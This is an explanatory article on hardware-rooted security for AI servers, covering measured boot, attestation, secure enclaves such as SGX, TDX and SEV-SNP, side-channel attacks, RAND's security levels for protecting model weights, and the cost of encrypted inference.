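# Hardware-rooted security for AI systems: trusted chips, side-channel attacks and secure enclaves

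## The layers of an AI server and the terms used

Hardware-rooted security bases a computer system's protection on its chips, and on small pieces of code fixed inside them, instead of on software alone. It matters for AI because a trained model is a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Companies keep these files, along with their customers' conversations, on servers that often belong to someone else. The subject includes chips that can prove what software they are running, processors that shield a program from the rest of the machine, and researchers' attacks on both.

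### One request on its way down

When a user sends a question to a hosted language model, it travels over the internet in encrypted form to an application. This is an ordinary web service that checks the user's login, adds the earlier messages and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and passes the whole text to the inference engine. The inference engine is the program that runs the model. It loads the weights, breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the answer one token at a time, usually for many users at once. To avoid repeating work, it stores intermediate results for text it has already processed in a key-value cache. Because this cache is derived directly from the conversation, it is about as sensitive as the conversation itself.

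The engine runs on the server's central processor (CPU), but the CPU mostly directs the work. The heavy computation happens on the graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel (elsiejang1, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*). The GPU driver passes the engine's instructions to the GPU. Part of the driver sits in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which divides memory and processor time among programs. In most clouds, a hypervisor runs below the kernel. This software divides one server among several virtual machines, each of which looks to its user like a separate computer. The hypervisor can normally read all of their memory.

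The next layer is firmware, the software stored in a device that starts and runs the device, beneath the operating system. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the code that starts a server's main processor (UEFI, the successor to the BIOS), the firmware of the board management controller (BMC), and the firmware of plug-in devices and accelerator cards. The BMC is a small second computer on the main board. Operators use it to restart or reinstall a server remotely, even while the main processor is off.

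The bottom layer consists of the chips, their memory and the links between them. The CPU's memory sits on modules that plug into the main board, while a data-centre GPU has its own high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the chip. A standard connection called PCIe joins the CPU and GPU. Large models need several GPUs, so further links carry intermediate results between them.

Encryption protects the user's question on the network and the model's weights on disk, but a conventional processor must decrypt both to compute with them, so both are readable in memory while the model answers. An intruder or employee who controls the operating system, the hypervisor or the cloud provider's administrative tools can read them there. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) notes that a provider with access to the hypervisor sees weights and user context unencrypted, whatever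 protections the application adds above it.

Control over these layers is split among several companies. On a server that a model developer rents as a virtual machine, the usual division looks like this:

| Layer | Who writes or makes it | Who can change it once the server is running |
|---|---|---|
| Application, inference engine, weights | Model developer, often using open-source engines | Model developer |
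| GPU driver | GPU maker | Model developer, as administrator of the virtual machine |
| Operating system in the virtual machine | Software vendor or open-source project | Model developer |
| Hypervisor | Cloud operator or software vendor | Cloud operator |
| Main-board and BMC firmware | Board maker and its suppliers | Cloud operator, with updates from the board maker |
| CPU and GPU firmware | Chip maker | Cloud operator, with updates that the chip maker signs |
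| CPU and GPU | Chip maker | Nobody, short of replacing the chip |
| Memory modules, cards, cables | Memory, board and network suppliers | Anyone who can open the server |

A developer that owns its data centres is also its own cloud operator. Many developers use both their own data centres and rented ones. elsiejang1 notes that by November 2025 Anthropic had partnerships with all three major cloud providers and ran its models on Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as on Nvidia's GPUs. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so they are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that handles them.

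### What there is to protect

The weights are the most expensive item. Running a stolen model costs very little compared with training one, and elsiejang1 adds that the thief can remove its safety measures. Users care more about their prompts and outputs, which may contain medical records or business plans. The cloud provider wants to host both without asking model owners or users to trust it with their raw data.

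Decryption keys belong on the list because they are so small. A typical 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, while a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. At one byte per second, the key would leak in about half a minute, while the model would take more than 4,000 years. An attacker who already has the encrypted model file needs only the key to decrypt it, so a leak far too slow to extract the weights directly can still expose them.

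The last asset is the correctness of results. A server that returns wrong answers, or answers from a different model than the one the customer paid for, does harm even if it discloses no confidential data.

Security engineers want three properties of such assets. Confidentiality means that nobody reads them without permission, integrity means that nobody alters them unnoticed, and availability means that they are there when needed. Forough and colleagues divide security more finely, into nine goals. For example, they separate the confidentiality of the model (weights and system prompt) from that of its working memory (conversation history and key-value cache). Freshness, a refinement of integrity, guarantees that data read from memory is the version most recently written. Without it, an attacker can replace current data with an old but genuine copy, which will pass a check that tests only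 whether the data is genuine.

### Who has to behave for a claim to hold

No design resists every attacker. A threat model is a statement of which attackers a design should resist and which it leaves out. A claim like "the weights are safe" means little without a threat model.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. NIST's glossary entry, *trusted computing base (TCB)*, defines it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system" that enforce a security policy. Many newcomers misread "trusted" as praise. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes trust, which is a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system. A component belongs to the TCB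 if its failure would break the security claim, whether or not it deserves confidence.

On the rented server above, the claim "only the developer can read the weights" depends on a very large trusted computing base. It contains the hypervisor, the main-board firmware, the BMC, the GPU and its firmware, and in effect every administrator at the cloud operator. Confidential computing is the industry's attempt to shorten that list. It means processing data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called a secure enclave. A TEE is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE, so the hypervisor should not be able to read or alter it.

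However few components a system has to trust, it must trust at least one. This root of trust, usually a key and some fixed code in a chip, is assumed to be sound, and the other checks start from it. Bartock and colleagues advise keeping it as small as possible. They also note that an attacker could rewrite a root of trust in ordinary firmware, while one in permanent read-only memory is much harder to change, so its maker may be unable to repair a flaw found after the chip has shipped.

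### Secure boot and measured boot

When a server powers on, fixed code in a chip starts the firmware, which starts a bootloader, which starts the kernel. Each stage loads the next and hands over control, so anyone who alters an early stage can alter everything after it.

Secure boot protects this sequence by blocking code that lacks a valid digital signature. Each stage checks the next stage's signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify, before letting it run. Old code with a known flaw may still have a valid signature, and it will run unless someone has revoked it.

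Measured boot refuses nothing and keeps a record. In this field a measurement is a cryptographic hash of a program or settings file: a short fingerprint, typically of 256 bits, that comes out different if even one bit of the input changes. Each stage measures the next before handing over control, and sends the result to a register in protected hardware. On many servers that hardware is a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component with its own keys and memory. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only extend it, by this rule:

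new value = H(old value || measurement)

Here H is the hash function and || means that the two values are joined end to end. Birkholz and colleagues use a device with read-only startup code, a bootloader and a kernel as their example, and mention that the kernel could go on to measure an application. With an inference engine as that application, there are three measurements:

```
R0 = 000...0                            at power-on
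R1 = H(R0 || H(bootloader))             startup code measures the bootloader
R2 = H(R1 || H(kernel))                 bootloader measures the kernel
R3 = H(R2 || H(inference engine))       kernel measures the engine
```

Suppose an attacker has altered the kernel. The bootloader measures it before it runs, so R2 comes out wrong, and so does R3. The malicious kernel can then report any measurement for the engine, but it can't remove its own, which is already in the register. To bring the register back to the expected R3, the attacker would have to find a value x for which H(wrong R2 || x) equals R3, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with a sound hash function. Because the update is a one-way hash, measurements cannot be taken out again, as Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*. Measuring the same three programs in a different order also gives a different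 final value.

Settings, like programs, need to be measured, because changing a kernel option can switch off a protection without changing the kernel's code. The documentation for systemd, a widely used set of startup software for Linux, describes recording the bootloader's configuration file and the kernel command line, which is the list of options the kernel receives when it starts.

The method has two weaknesses. First, R3 depends only on what the server loaded at startup, so it doesn't change if an attacker takes over the kernel an hour later. Second, the startup code runs first, so no earlier stage checks it. If that code reports the hash of a good bootloader and then runs a bad one, every later value will look right.

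### Attestation

A record inside a server is of little use to a customer who distrusts the server's owner. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, the executive director of an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, imagines asking an acquaintance, Phil, to run a program inside a TEE because he does not trust Phil with it. Phil says he has done so, but Bursell has no more reason to believe this than he had to trust Phil with the program.

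Attestation uses a signed report from a chip to show a remote party what hardware and software is running. The customer normally first sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The chip combines this number with its measurements and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. A verifier, which may be the customer's own program or a separate service, then checks that the signature is genuine and that the measurements match known good values. Birkholz and colleagues call the reporting device the attester, and the party that acts on the verifier's result the relying party.

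One of their use cases is protecting a machine-learning model. The encrypted model is already on the device, and the manufacturer's server releases the decryption key only after the device passes attestation. Under measured boot, the altered server still starts, but it fails attestation and so never receives the key.

A matching measurement shows that the expected code is there, but not that the code is free of flaws. A report also covers only the parts that someone measured. Birkholz and colleagues discuss composite devices, such as a router with many slots, where each slot produces its own evidence and a main slot gathers it and passes it on. A server with eight GPUs is structured similarly. A customer who receives evidence only about its CPU learns nothing about the GPUs that will hold the weights.

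### Kinds of attack and kinds of attacker

Attacks on hardware fall into four classes:

- Observation. The attacker reads a side channel, an unintended signal such as timing, power use or memory traffic, and infers secrets from it.
- Disturbance. In a fault attack, the attacker makes hardware compute or store something wrongly; Rowhammer, for instance, flips bits in memory by repeatedly activating neighbouring rows.
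- Altered firmware. The attacker changes the code beneath the operating system, where reinstalling the operating system does not remove it.
- Altered or tapped hardware. The attacker swaps a component or adds one, such as an interposer, a circuit board placed between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic.

Measured boot mainly helps detect altered firmware. A side-channel attack doesn't change the measurements, and an interposer might not either, because the hashes cover code and settings, not wiring.

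How practical each of these is depends on the attacker's access. Forough and colleagues rank adversaries by privilege, and their classes include external attackers, compromised fellow tenants and malicious infrastructure operators. A threat model for hardware also needs to include people with physical access to the server.

A remote attacker has access only to what the service offers everyone or to what passes over the network. The attacker can send prompts, read the replies, and measure how long the replies take and how large they are.

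A fellow tenant is another customer who rents space on the same physical server to run his own programs. The hypervisor keeps him out of other customers' memory, but he may share hardware with them. Bartock and colleagues describe how sharing a cache, the small, fast memory inside a processor, can leak information. One program's owner can time his own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache another program has used.

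The malicious operator controls the hypervisor and the host's software, and can often install firmware. He can pause a virtual machine, move it, or restart it as often as he likes. The term covers a bribed administrator or an intruder with an administrator's password, as well as a dishonest company. No defense can guarantee availability against this attacker, because he can always switch the server off.

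A person in the server room can open the case, attach probes, remove memory modules and swap cards. This might be a technician with ten minutes, or the owner of the building with as much time as they want. Someone who intercepts the server during delivery can do similar things before it first runs.

An attacker can move between these positions during an attack. A remote attacker who finds a flaw in the inference engine can gain a tenant's access, and a tenant who breaks out of a virtual machine into the hypervisor then has the operator's powers. However, no software flaw gives an attacker physical access to the memory modules.

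## The argument that software security depends on hardware

The case for anchoring security in hardware rests on a short argument:

1. A server can compute with model weights only after decrypting them.
2. Whoever controls one layer of the server can read and change the layers above it.
3. A program learns about its machine only through that machine, so no program can vouch for the hardware it runs on.
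4. The safety of weights in use therefore depends on the lowest layers, and in the end on the chips, behaving as the designers assumed.

None of this is specific to AI. Computer scientists worked out most of it decades ago, for shared mainframes and operating systems.

### Where an encrypted weight file becomes readable

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) points out that model weights are useful mainly online, where they are used to answer users' requests, so their owner has to keep decrypting and deploying them. By contrast, a certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites, can keep its most important key on a machine that never connects to the internet, and a cryptocurrency owner can do the same with a savings wallet.

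Loading a model takes its weight file through these stages:

| Stage | Conventional server | Server whose GPU does the decrypting |
|---|---|---|
| On disk | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Crossing the storage network | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| In the CPU's memory | **Readable** | Encrypted |
| Crossing the PCIe link to the GPU | Readable | Encrypted |
| In the GPU's memory and computing cores | Readable | **Readable** |
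| On links to other GPUs (mostly intermediate results) | Readable | Readable, unless the links have their own encryption |

On the conventional server, the inference engine fetches the decryption key and writes the decrypted weights into the CPU's memory. The key sits in the same memory, where the hypervisor or anyone with a probe on the memory modules can read both. The right-hand column follows OpenAI's proposal, in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, so a thief finds nothing useful in main memory or on the PCIe link. The GPU still holds the weights in readable form, because ordinary multiplication requires the actual numbers.

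Cryptographers know ways to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, so the first premise is not true of all computation. It holds for today's large language models because those methods require too much computing power.

### Each layer depends on the one below

A layer that starts the layers above it, or controls their memory, can read them or replace them with altered versions. Secure enclaves are meant to prevent this, but they depend on the processor to keep the kernel and the hypervisor out.

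The hardest test of this premise is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that merits more confidence than almost any other software. Its developers have proved mathematically that its code matches its specification. *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* describes a further proof that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C let information pass between programs only where the security policy permits.

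seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers still take for granted. The hardware has to work as their formal model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code have to be right. Devices that access memory directly, without going through the CPU, must either be absent or behave well, since a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. That is a demanding assumption for an AI server, where GPUs and network cards read and write main memory directly all the time.

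The list of assumptions used to be longer, because the information-flow proof also assumed a correct compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code). The seL4 developers later built tools that check the compiler's output on some processors, so a faulty compiler no longer matters there. They think further work could in theory remove the gaps in assembly and boot code too. But they also say that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, such as that no cosmic ray has flipped a bit in memory, so seL4's security still depends on hardware.

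### A program cannot check its own machine

Software cannot verify the hardware it relies on by inspecting it from inside. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) explained why such inspection fails, using an attack he had built himself.

Ken Thompson altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He compiled this version once and then deleted the alterations from the source. The source code of the login program and the compiler now looked clean, but every new compiler built with the altered one still carried the back door.

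Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted tools used to build or run it. He said he could also have planted his bug in an assembler, a loader or microcode. Microcode consists of small programs inside a processor that carry out complex instructions. Such bugs are harder to detect at lower levels, and he thought a well-installed microcode bug would be almost impossible to find.

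His demonstration shows that a check is only as reliable as the system that runs it. A program that hashes its server's firmware, for example, is hashing whatever bytes that firmware supplies. The demonstration doesn't show how many real chips contain back doors.

In his doctoral dissertation, David A. Wheeler developed a way to catch Thompson's compiler. The inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final output bit for bit with the suspect compiler. This works because the second compiler comes from outside the suspect system. Attestation also relies on evidence from outside the software being inspected, but that evidence comes from a chip, which the customer then has to trust.

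### Correct software can leak

Secrets can also leak when no layer is malicious and every program meets its specification. The theory dates back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which describes a customer who runs another person's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to that person.

Blocking files and messages does not stop a confined program from leaking information. Suppose the system prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The confined program can open a file or leave it closed, and an accomplice who tries to write to that file learns one bit each time. The confined program can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and the accomplice can read the pattern from how fast the machine responds. Lampson called routes of this last kind covert channels, because nobody intended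 them to carry information. He noted that, with suitable coding, any effect on performance, however small, can carry a message, though perhaps very slowly.

A covert channel differs from a side channel in that the sender leaks on purpose, but both often run through the same hardware.

Lampson's remedy relied on the supervisor, which today would be the operating system or the hypervisor. The customer has to trust the supervisor, which has to find and block every channel, if necessary by slowing programs down or generating false disk activity. He also offered the less demanding alternative of accepting some leakage and capping its rate.

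An operating system can do this only for the parts of the processor it can control, and it can't control many of the parts that affect speed. Software and hardware makers both rely on the instruction set, which lists the commands a processor accepts and the result each must give. The command to load a number from memory must return the number stored at the requested address, but the instruction set doesn't specify how long this takes. It may take a few clock cycles if a copy is already in the cache, or a few hundred if the number has to come from main memory. Leaving the timing open lets chip makers speed up each generation without breaking old programs.

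Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, showed how much can leak through this gap. To save time, a processor predicts the outcome of a check, such as whether a position lies inside a table, and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, as the instruction set requires, but does not undo changes to the cache. In a Spectre attack, the attacker provokes a wrong prediction, so that the victim's program briefly reads a secret that its check should have blocked and then accesses a memory location that depends on the secret. By timing memory accesses afterwards, the attacker can work out which location that was.

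Meltdown bypassed the isolation between ordinary programs and the kernel. When a program tried to read kernel memory, the affected processors, most of them Intel's, raised the error required by the instruction set. But by then they had already used the forbidden data in later instructions, which left traces in the cache.

The victim's software didn't need to contain a bug in the usual sense. A mathematical proof that the table check was correct would have been valid but would not have stopped the attack. Operating-system makers stopped Meltdown by hiding most kernel memory while other programs run. Spectre has needed a long series of partial fixes in compilers, operating systems and microcode.

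seL4's developers state openly that their confidentiality proof leaves out timing channels. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes their research group's attempt to close that gap. There are two ways to stop one program's activity from affecting another's speed. The operating system can give each program its own part of a cache, or it can clear the shared state when it switches between programs and then wait until a fixed time, so that the length of the clearing reveals nothing either. The large caches outside a processor core allow the first method, with some waste of memory. The small caches and prediction tables inside the core do not, so the system has to clear them.

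Ge, an earlier member of Sison's group, tested x86 and two Arm platforms in 2019. All of them lacked commands to clear many parts of the core's internal state, and in some cases the features involved could not be switched off either, so some timing channels were impossible to close. This is the most direct evidence that software security depends on hardware, because the operating system's developers knew what they needed to do and the chips provided no way to do it. The group, working with ETH Zürich, now has a processor based on the open RISC-V instruction set that offers the missing commands. Ge's tests covered CPUs but not GPUs.

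### How the argument reached AI

RAND (2024), a US research organization, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its authors interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. The report then defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system at each level can likely stop:

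| Level | Attackers | Some of the hardware and physical measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Devices with a root of trust; processor features that hinder common exploits |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Guarded data centres; tracking of every network device |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights; security-minded hardware purchasing |
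| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate; source-code audits of hardware |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Complete network isolation; formal verification of key hardware; very few permitted suppliers |

From SL4 upward, RAND's list rules out relying on any software assurance or general-purpose hardware at security-critical points, and calls for critical security assumptions to be implemented in hardware. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next strategic step, though the report called the technology "nascent and not production-ready" in mid-2024. The report also judged SL5 impossible at the time.

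In May 2024, OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU and having GPUs prove that they are genuine and unaltered. It also wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt weights, or a user could encrypt a question, for particular chips. OpenAI conceded that confidential computing on CPUs had had vulnerabilities and that nobody should expect the GPU versions to be flawless. A year later, *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* (Egan, 2025) listed what whole clusters of accelerators still lacked: efficient attestation and key management, secure links between chips, and protection of the chips' own memory.

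*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent work on the highest security level, SL5. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is meant to protect against an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

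The design treats the rest of the server as untrusted by the AI accelerator. The accelerator controls which parts of its memory the server can access, and the server can't override this even with administrator rights. Before decrypting incoming data, the accelerator must cut off the server's access, and it can restore access only after encrypting everything again. It accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and it encrypts the data it sends to other accelerators.

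Commercial chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the CPU, so a broken CPU also endangers the GPU. Chip makers' threat models leave out physical attacks. Another weakness is what the draft calls a composition attack, in which a compromised server runs a series of individually approved operations that together copy out the weights. Checking each operation's signature doesn't prevent this. The accelerator would also have to check the order of operations, or the developer would have to combine them into larger blocks and verify that the blocks leak nothing.

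The draft also revives Lampson's cheaper alternative. Model weights are kept in isolated sections of the network with a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, which should prevent their theft even if other measures fail. The restriction is severe, because any data above the limit has to leave on encrypted physical media, and the draft acknowledges that this might rule out training one model across several sites.

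Some authors doubt that companies can build all this on their own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 needs secure sites and counterintelligence support that only a government can supply, and that companies will underinvest because they bear the cost while much of the benefit goes to society. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national program in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends starting smaller, with a pilot project to find out whether secure inference is feasible and what it would cost.

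### Most break-ins need no hardware attack

A critic can accept every premise of this argument and still think hardware security is a distraction, because attackers take the easiest route, which seldom involves attacking a chip. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers 12,195 confirmed breaches, found that 22 percent began with stolen credentials, 20 percent with the exploitation of a software vulnerability and 16 percent with phishing.

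AI companies have had similar trouble. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading ones at roughly SL3 and describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. An enclave does not stop an intruder who uses access that the company granted to someone else.

One reply is that breach statistics miss the best attacks. Lampson observed that programs leaking data generally leave no evidence, unlike programs that compute wrong results. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. These are good reasons to be cautious about the statistics, but we don't know how the hidden attacks worked, and they may have used stolen passwords too.

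A better reply is that hardware limits what an attacker can do with a stolen password. A cloud administrator's credentials are enough to read the weights on a conventional server, but they should not be on a server whose processor keeps the hypervisor out of the model's memory. This protection does not extend to the model developer's own staff. Anyone with the right to load the weights onto an approved machine can still use that right inside an enclave, and so can anyone who steals that person's credentials.

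The objection is sound advice on priorities for most organizations. RAND itself recommends putting mature controls in place at one level before paying for the next. It makes an exception for measures that take years to prepare, and new chip features clearly qualify. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an AI company has to talk to chip makers during the design phase, since it cannot influence the design afterwards.

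The objection does not refute the argument, because it addresses a different question. The premises establish that the weights are exposed if the chip fails. They do not establish how likely the chip is to fail, or how likely anyone is to try to make it fail, and further reasoning cannot supply those probabilities. RAND's interviews with experts show how hard such estimates are to get. The interviewees largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely on side-channel attacks. On the highest levels, some thought that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

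### Trust moves to the chip and power to its maker

Another objection is that hardware itself runs software. Modern processors contain microcode, and GPUs run firmware on small built-in controllers. Customers usually cannot read this code. Thiergart and colleagues want strict protection for firmware because it "implements all other security mechanisms", so an attacker who can modify it can turn them off. A flaw in one company's chip is also a wider threat than a dishonest administrator, because it exposes all of the company's customers at once rather than one data centre.

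Some advocates ignore this problem. dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) promises to replace assumed software integrity with "verifiable hardware-level proof". RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a company's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, which published physical attacks contradict. A signed attestation report proves only that someone signed it with a certain key. Users must still assume that the key remains inside an uncompromised chip. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* is more careful, and lists the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and abuse-monitoring systems among the things that users of such services still have to trust.

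Moving trust to hardware can still be worthwhile. A developer on a rented server already relies on the chip maker, and a chip that works as described removes the cloud operator from the trusted computing base. Whether a given chip works as described has to be tested.

Engineers can sometimes avoid relying on a single maker. For links between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, one behind the other, so that an attacker has to break both. This doesn't work for accelerators, because each maker's chips would hold a readable copy of the weights.

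The late Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, objected on political grounds in the early 2000s, when the industry planned to put trusted computing into every PC. He asked who would control the PC. If a chip can prove to a remote company exactly which software is running, that company can refuse to deal with a machine whose owner has changed any of it. Anderson expected software makers to use this to lock in customers and enforce copy restrictions, and he warned that it could also be used for censorship.

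The objection is weaker in a rented data centre, where the cloud operator owns the server and customers want to limit its power over their data. But the chip maker's power is as great as Anderson feared. It signs the firmware and can declare a chip's keys invalid. OpenAI hoped that only GPUs belonging to authorized parties would be able to decrypt a model's weights. Somebody has to decide who is authorized, and a government could pressure the chip maker to decide as the government wants. Better engineering won't remove this problem, although open designs and verifiers that customers run themselves would reduce dependence on one company.

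### Computing on data that stays encrypted

If the host never saw readable data, its chips could be as bad as they liked. Cryptographers have two main methods for this.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key. The user encrypts a question, and the server runs the model on it and returns a result that only the user can decrypt.

In multiparty computation, several servers each hold a share of the data that reveals nothing by itself. Suppose the secret number is 5, and one server holds 83 while the other holds −78. To multiply the secret by 3, each server multiplies its own share, giving 249 and −234, which add up to 15. Neither server learns anything about the 5. (Real systems draw the shares at random from a fixed range.) Servers can add secret numbers, or multiply them by known numbers, without communicating. They have to exchange messages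 to multiply two secret numbers or compare them, and running a language model requires both operations constantly.

Neither method removes the need for trust altogether. Homomorphic encryption usually protects the user's question but leaves the model's weights readable on the server, so the host could steal them. Encrypting the weights too requires more computation. Multiparty computation can split both the weights and the question among several servers, but if enough of the operators combine their shares, they can reconstruct everything. In their basic forms, both methods also assume that the servers follow the procedure, so a cheating server could return a wrong answer. The user must also trust the chips in the device used to encrypt and decrypt the data.

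The main obstacle is speed. Dong, Lu and colleagues reported in *PUMA* (2023) that their three-server system took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. A single data-centre GPU produces a token from a model of that size in a few hundredths of a second, so the encrypted version was about 10,000 times slower.

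Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues did better in *SIGMA* (2024) by using GPUs and doing much of the work in advance. They ran a model with 13 billion weights in 44 seconds, not counting that earlier work. Moon, Yoo and colleagues reported in *THOR* (2024) that, with homomorphic encryption, one GPU took about ten minutes to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model with only 110 million weights.

Newer schemes may have narrowed the gap, but it would have to shrink by several orders of magnitude before a commercial chatbot could run this way. Encrypted computation is more realistic for small models and for rare, very sensitive queries where the user can wait.

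## What secure enclaves are designed to guarantee

A trusted execution environment on a rented server has to keep out both the administrator who controls the hypervisor and the technician who can reach the memory modules. It also has to give a remote customer some reason to believe that it does. The chip makers' specifications and white papers explain how their processors are supposed to do both.

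### Encryption, access checks and a key in the chip

Memory encryption is meant to protect data from a technician with physical access to the machine. The memory controller, the part of the processor that talks to the memory modules, encrypts data on its way out and decrypts it on its way back in. It uses a random key that the chip creates at startup and that no software can read. Anyone who pulls out a module or records the traffic between the modules and the processor gets only encrypted data. The data remains readable inside the processor.

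Memory encryption alone does little against the hypervisor, which runs on the same processor. The memory controller would decrypt data for it just as it would for any other program. The processor therefore also has to check which software is requesting access and block outside software from an enclave's memory. Designs that protect whole virtual machines usually also give each one its own encryption key, so a read with the wrong key returns nonsense.

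A signing key gives the customer reason to believe all this. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the usual arrangement. During manufacture, the maker writes a secret unique to each chip into fuses, tiny components that keep their value permanently. Only the chip's root of trust can read the secret. Each time the chip starts, the root of trust derives an identity key from the secret, and the identity key certifies the key that signs attestation reports. The maker has signed the identity key's public counterpart, so a customer can trace a report back to the maker.

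### SGX: part of a program

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which first appeared in 2015, protect part of a program. Most of the application runs normally, but the developer puts the code that handles secrets into an enclave, a region of the program's own memory that only code inside the region can read. The rest of the application can call the enclave only at entry points the developer fixed in advance.

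The operating system decides where the enclave's memory goes, as it does for any program. But the processor keeps its own record of which enclave each protected page (a block of 4,096 bytes) belongs to, and at which address the page should appear. The operating system can't write to this record. If it maps an enclave's page into another program's memory, or to the wrong address in the right enclave, the processor blocks the access. As the enclave loads, the processor also hashes the contents, position and permissions of its pages. The final hash is the measurement that goes into an attestation report.

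This design has a small trusted computing base, consisting of the processor and whatever code the developer put into the enclave, but it requires a lot of work from the developer. An enclave cannot open a file or a network connection itself, so it has to call the untrusted part of the application to do so, and it must check the results because a hostile operating system may return false ones.

### TDX and SEV-SNP: whole virtual machines

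Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) put an entire virtual machine inside the boundary, including its operating system. An inference engine and its GPU driver can run there largely unchanged. But the hypervisor still has to manage the server's memory, which creates a problem that encryption does not solve.

A virtual machine uses addresses that it treats as physical memory. The hypervisor normally keeps a page table that maps each of these addresses to a real page in the memory modules. For example, a virtual machine might store its list of authorized users at address 7 and a file uploaded by a stranger at address 8. A malicious hypervisor could edit the table so that address 7 leads to the stranger's file. Both pages belong to the same virtual machine, so both decrypt correctly, and the virtual machine would read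 the stranger's file as its list of users.

AMD lets the hypervisor control the page table, but the processor checks the result against a second table, the Reverse Map Table. For each real page, this table records which virtual machine owns the page and the address that machine should use for it. If the user list is in real page 90, the entry for page 90 is "virtual machine 3, address 7", and the entry for page 91, which holds the upload, is "virtual machine 3, address 8". If the hypervisor points address 7 at page 91, the processor detects that the entry for page 91 lists address 8 and blocks the access. The processor also stops the hypervisor from writing to either page.

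The hypervisor sometimes has legitimate reasons to move memory, so it can have the processor change an entry. This clears the mark showing that the virtual machine has accepted the page. The next time the virtual machine uses that address, it gets an error instead of someone else's data, and its operating system can detect the problem. The hypervisor may still be able to read the page in encrypted form, although newer AMD chips have an option to hide that too.

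Intel-signed software called the TDX module, rather than the hypervisor, controls the page tables for private memory. The module runs in its own processor mode and maintains secure page tables for each protected virtual machine. The hypervisor must call the module to add or remove a page. The module does not assign the same page to two virtual machines, and a page added after startup is unusable until the virtual machine accepts it. One bit in every address marks the memory as private or shared. The hypervisor's ordinary page tables map shared memory, which the virtual machine uses for data it has to send out.

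AMD's and Intel's chips also sign their reports differently. On AMD's chips, a small separate core called the secure processor signs them with a key derived from both the chip's secret and its firmware version numbers, so a chip running old firmware cannot produce a report that appears to come from newer firmware. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes Intel's process, which has more steps. The virtual machine gets a report from the TDX module and passes it to a "quoting enclave" elsewhere on the same server. The quoting enclave signs the report with an attestation key, and a key certified by Intel signs that attestation key.

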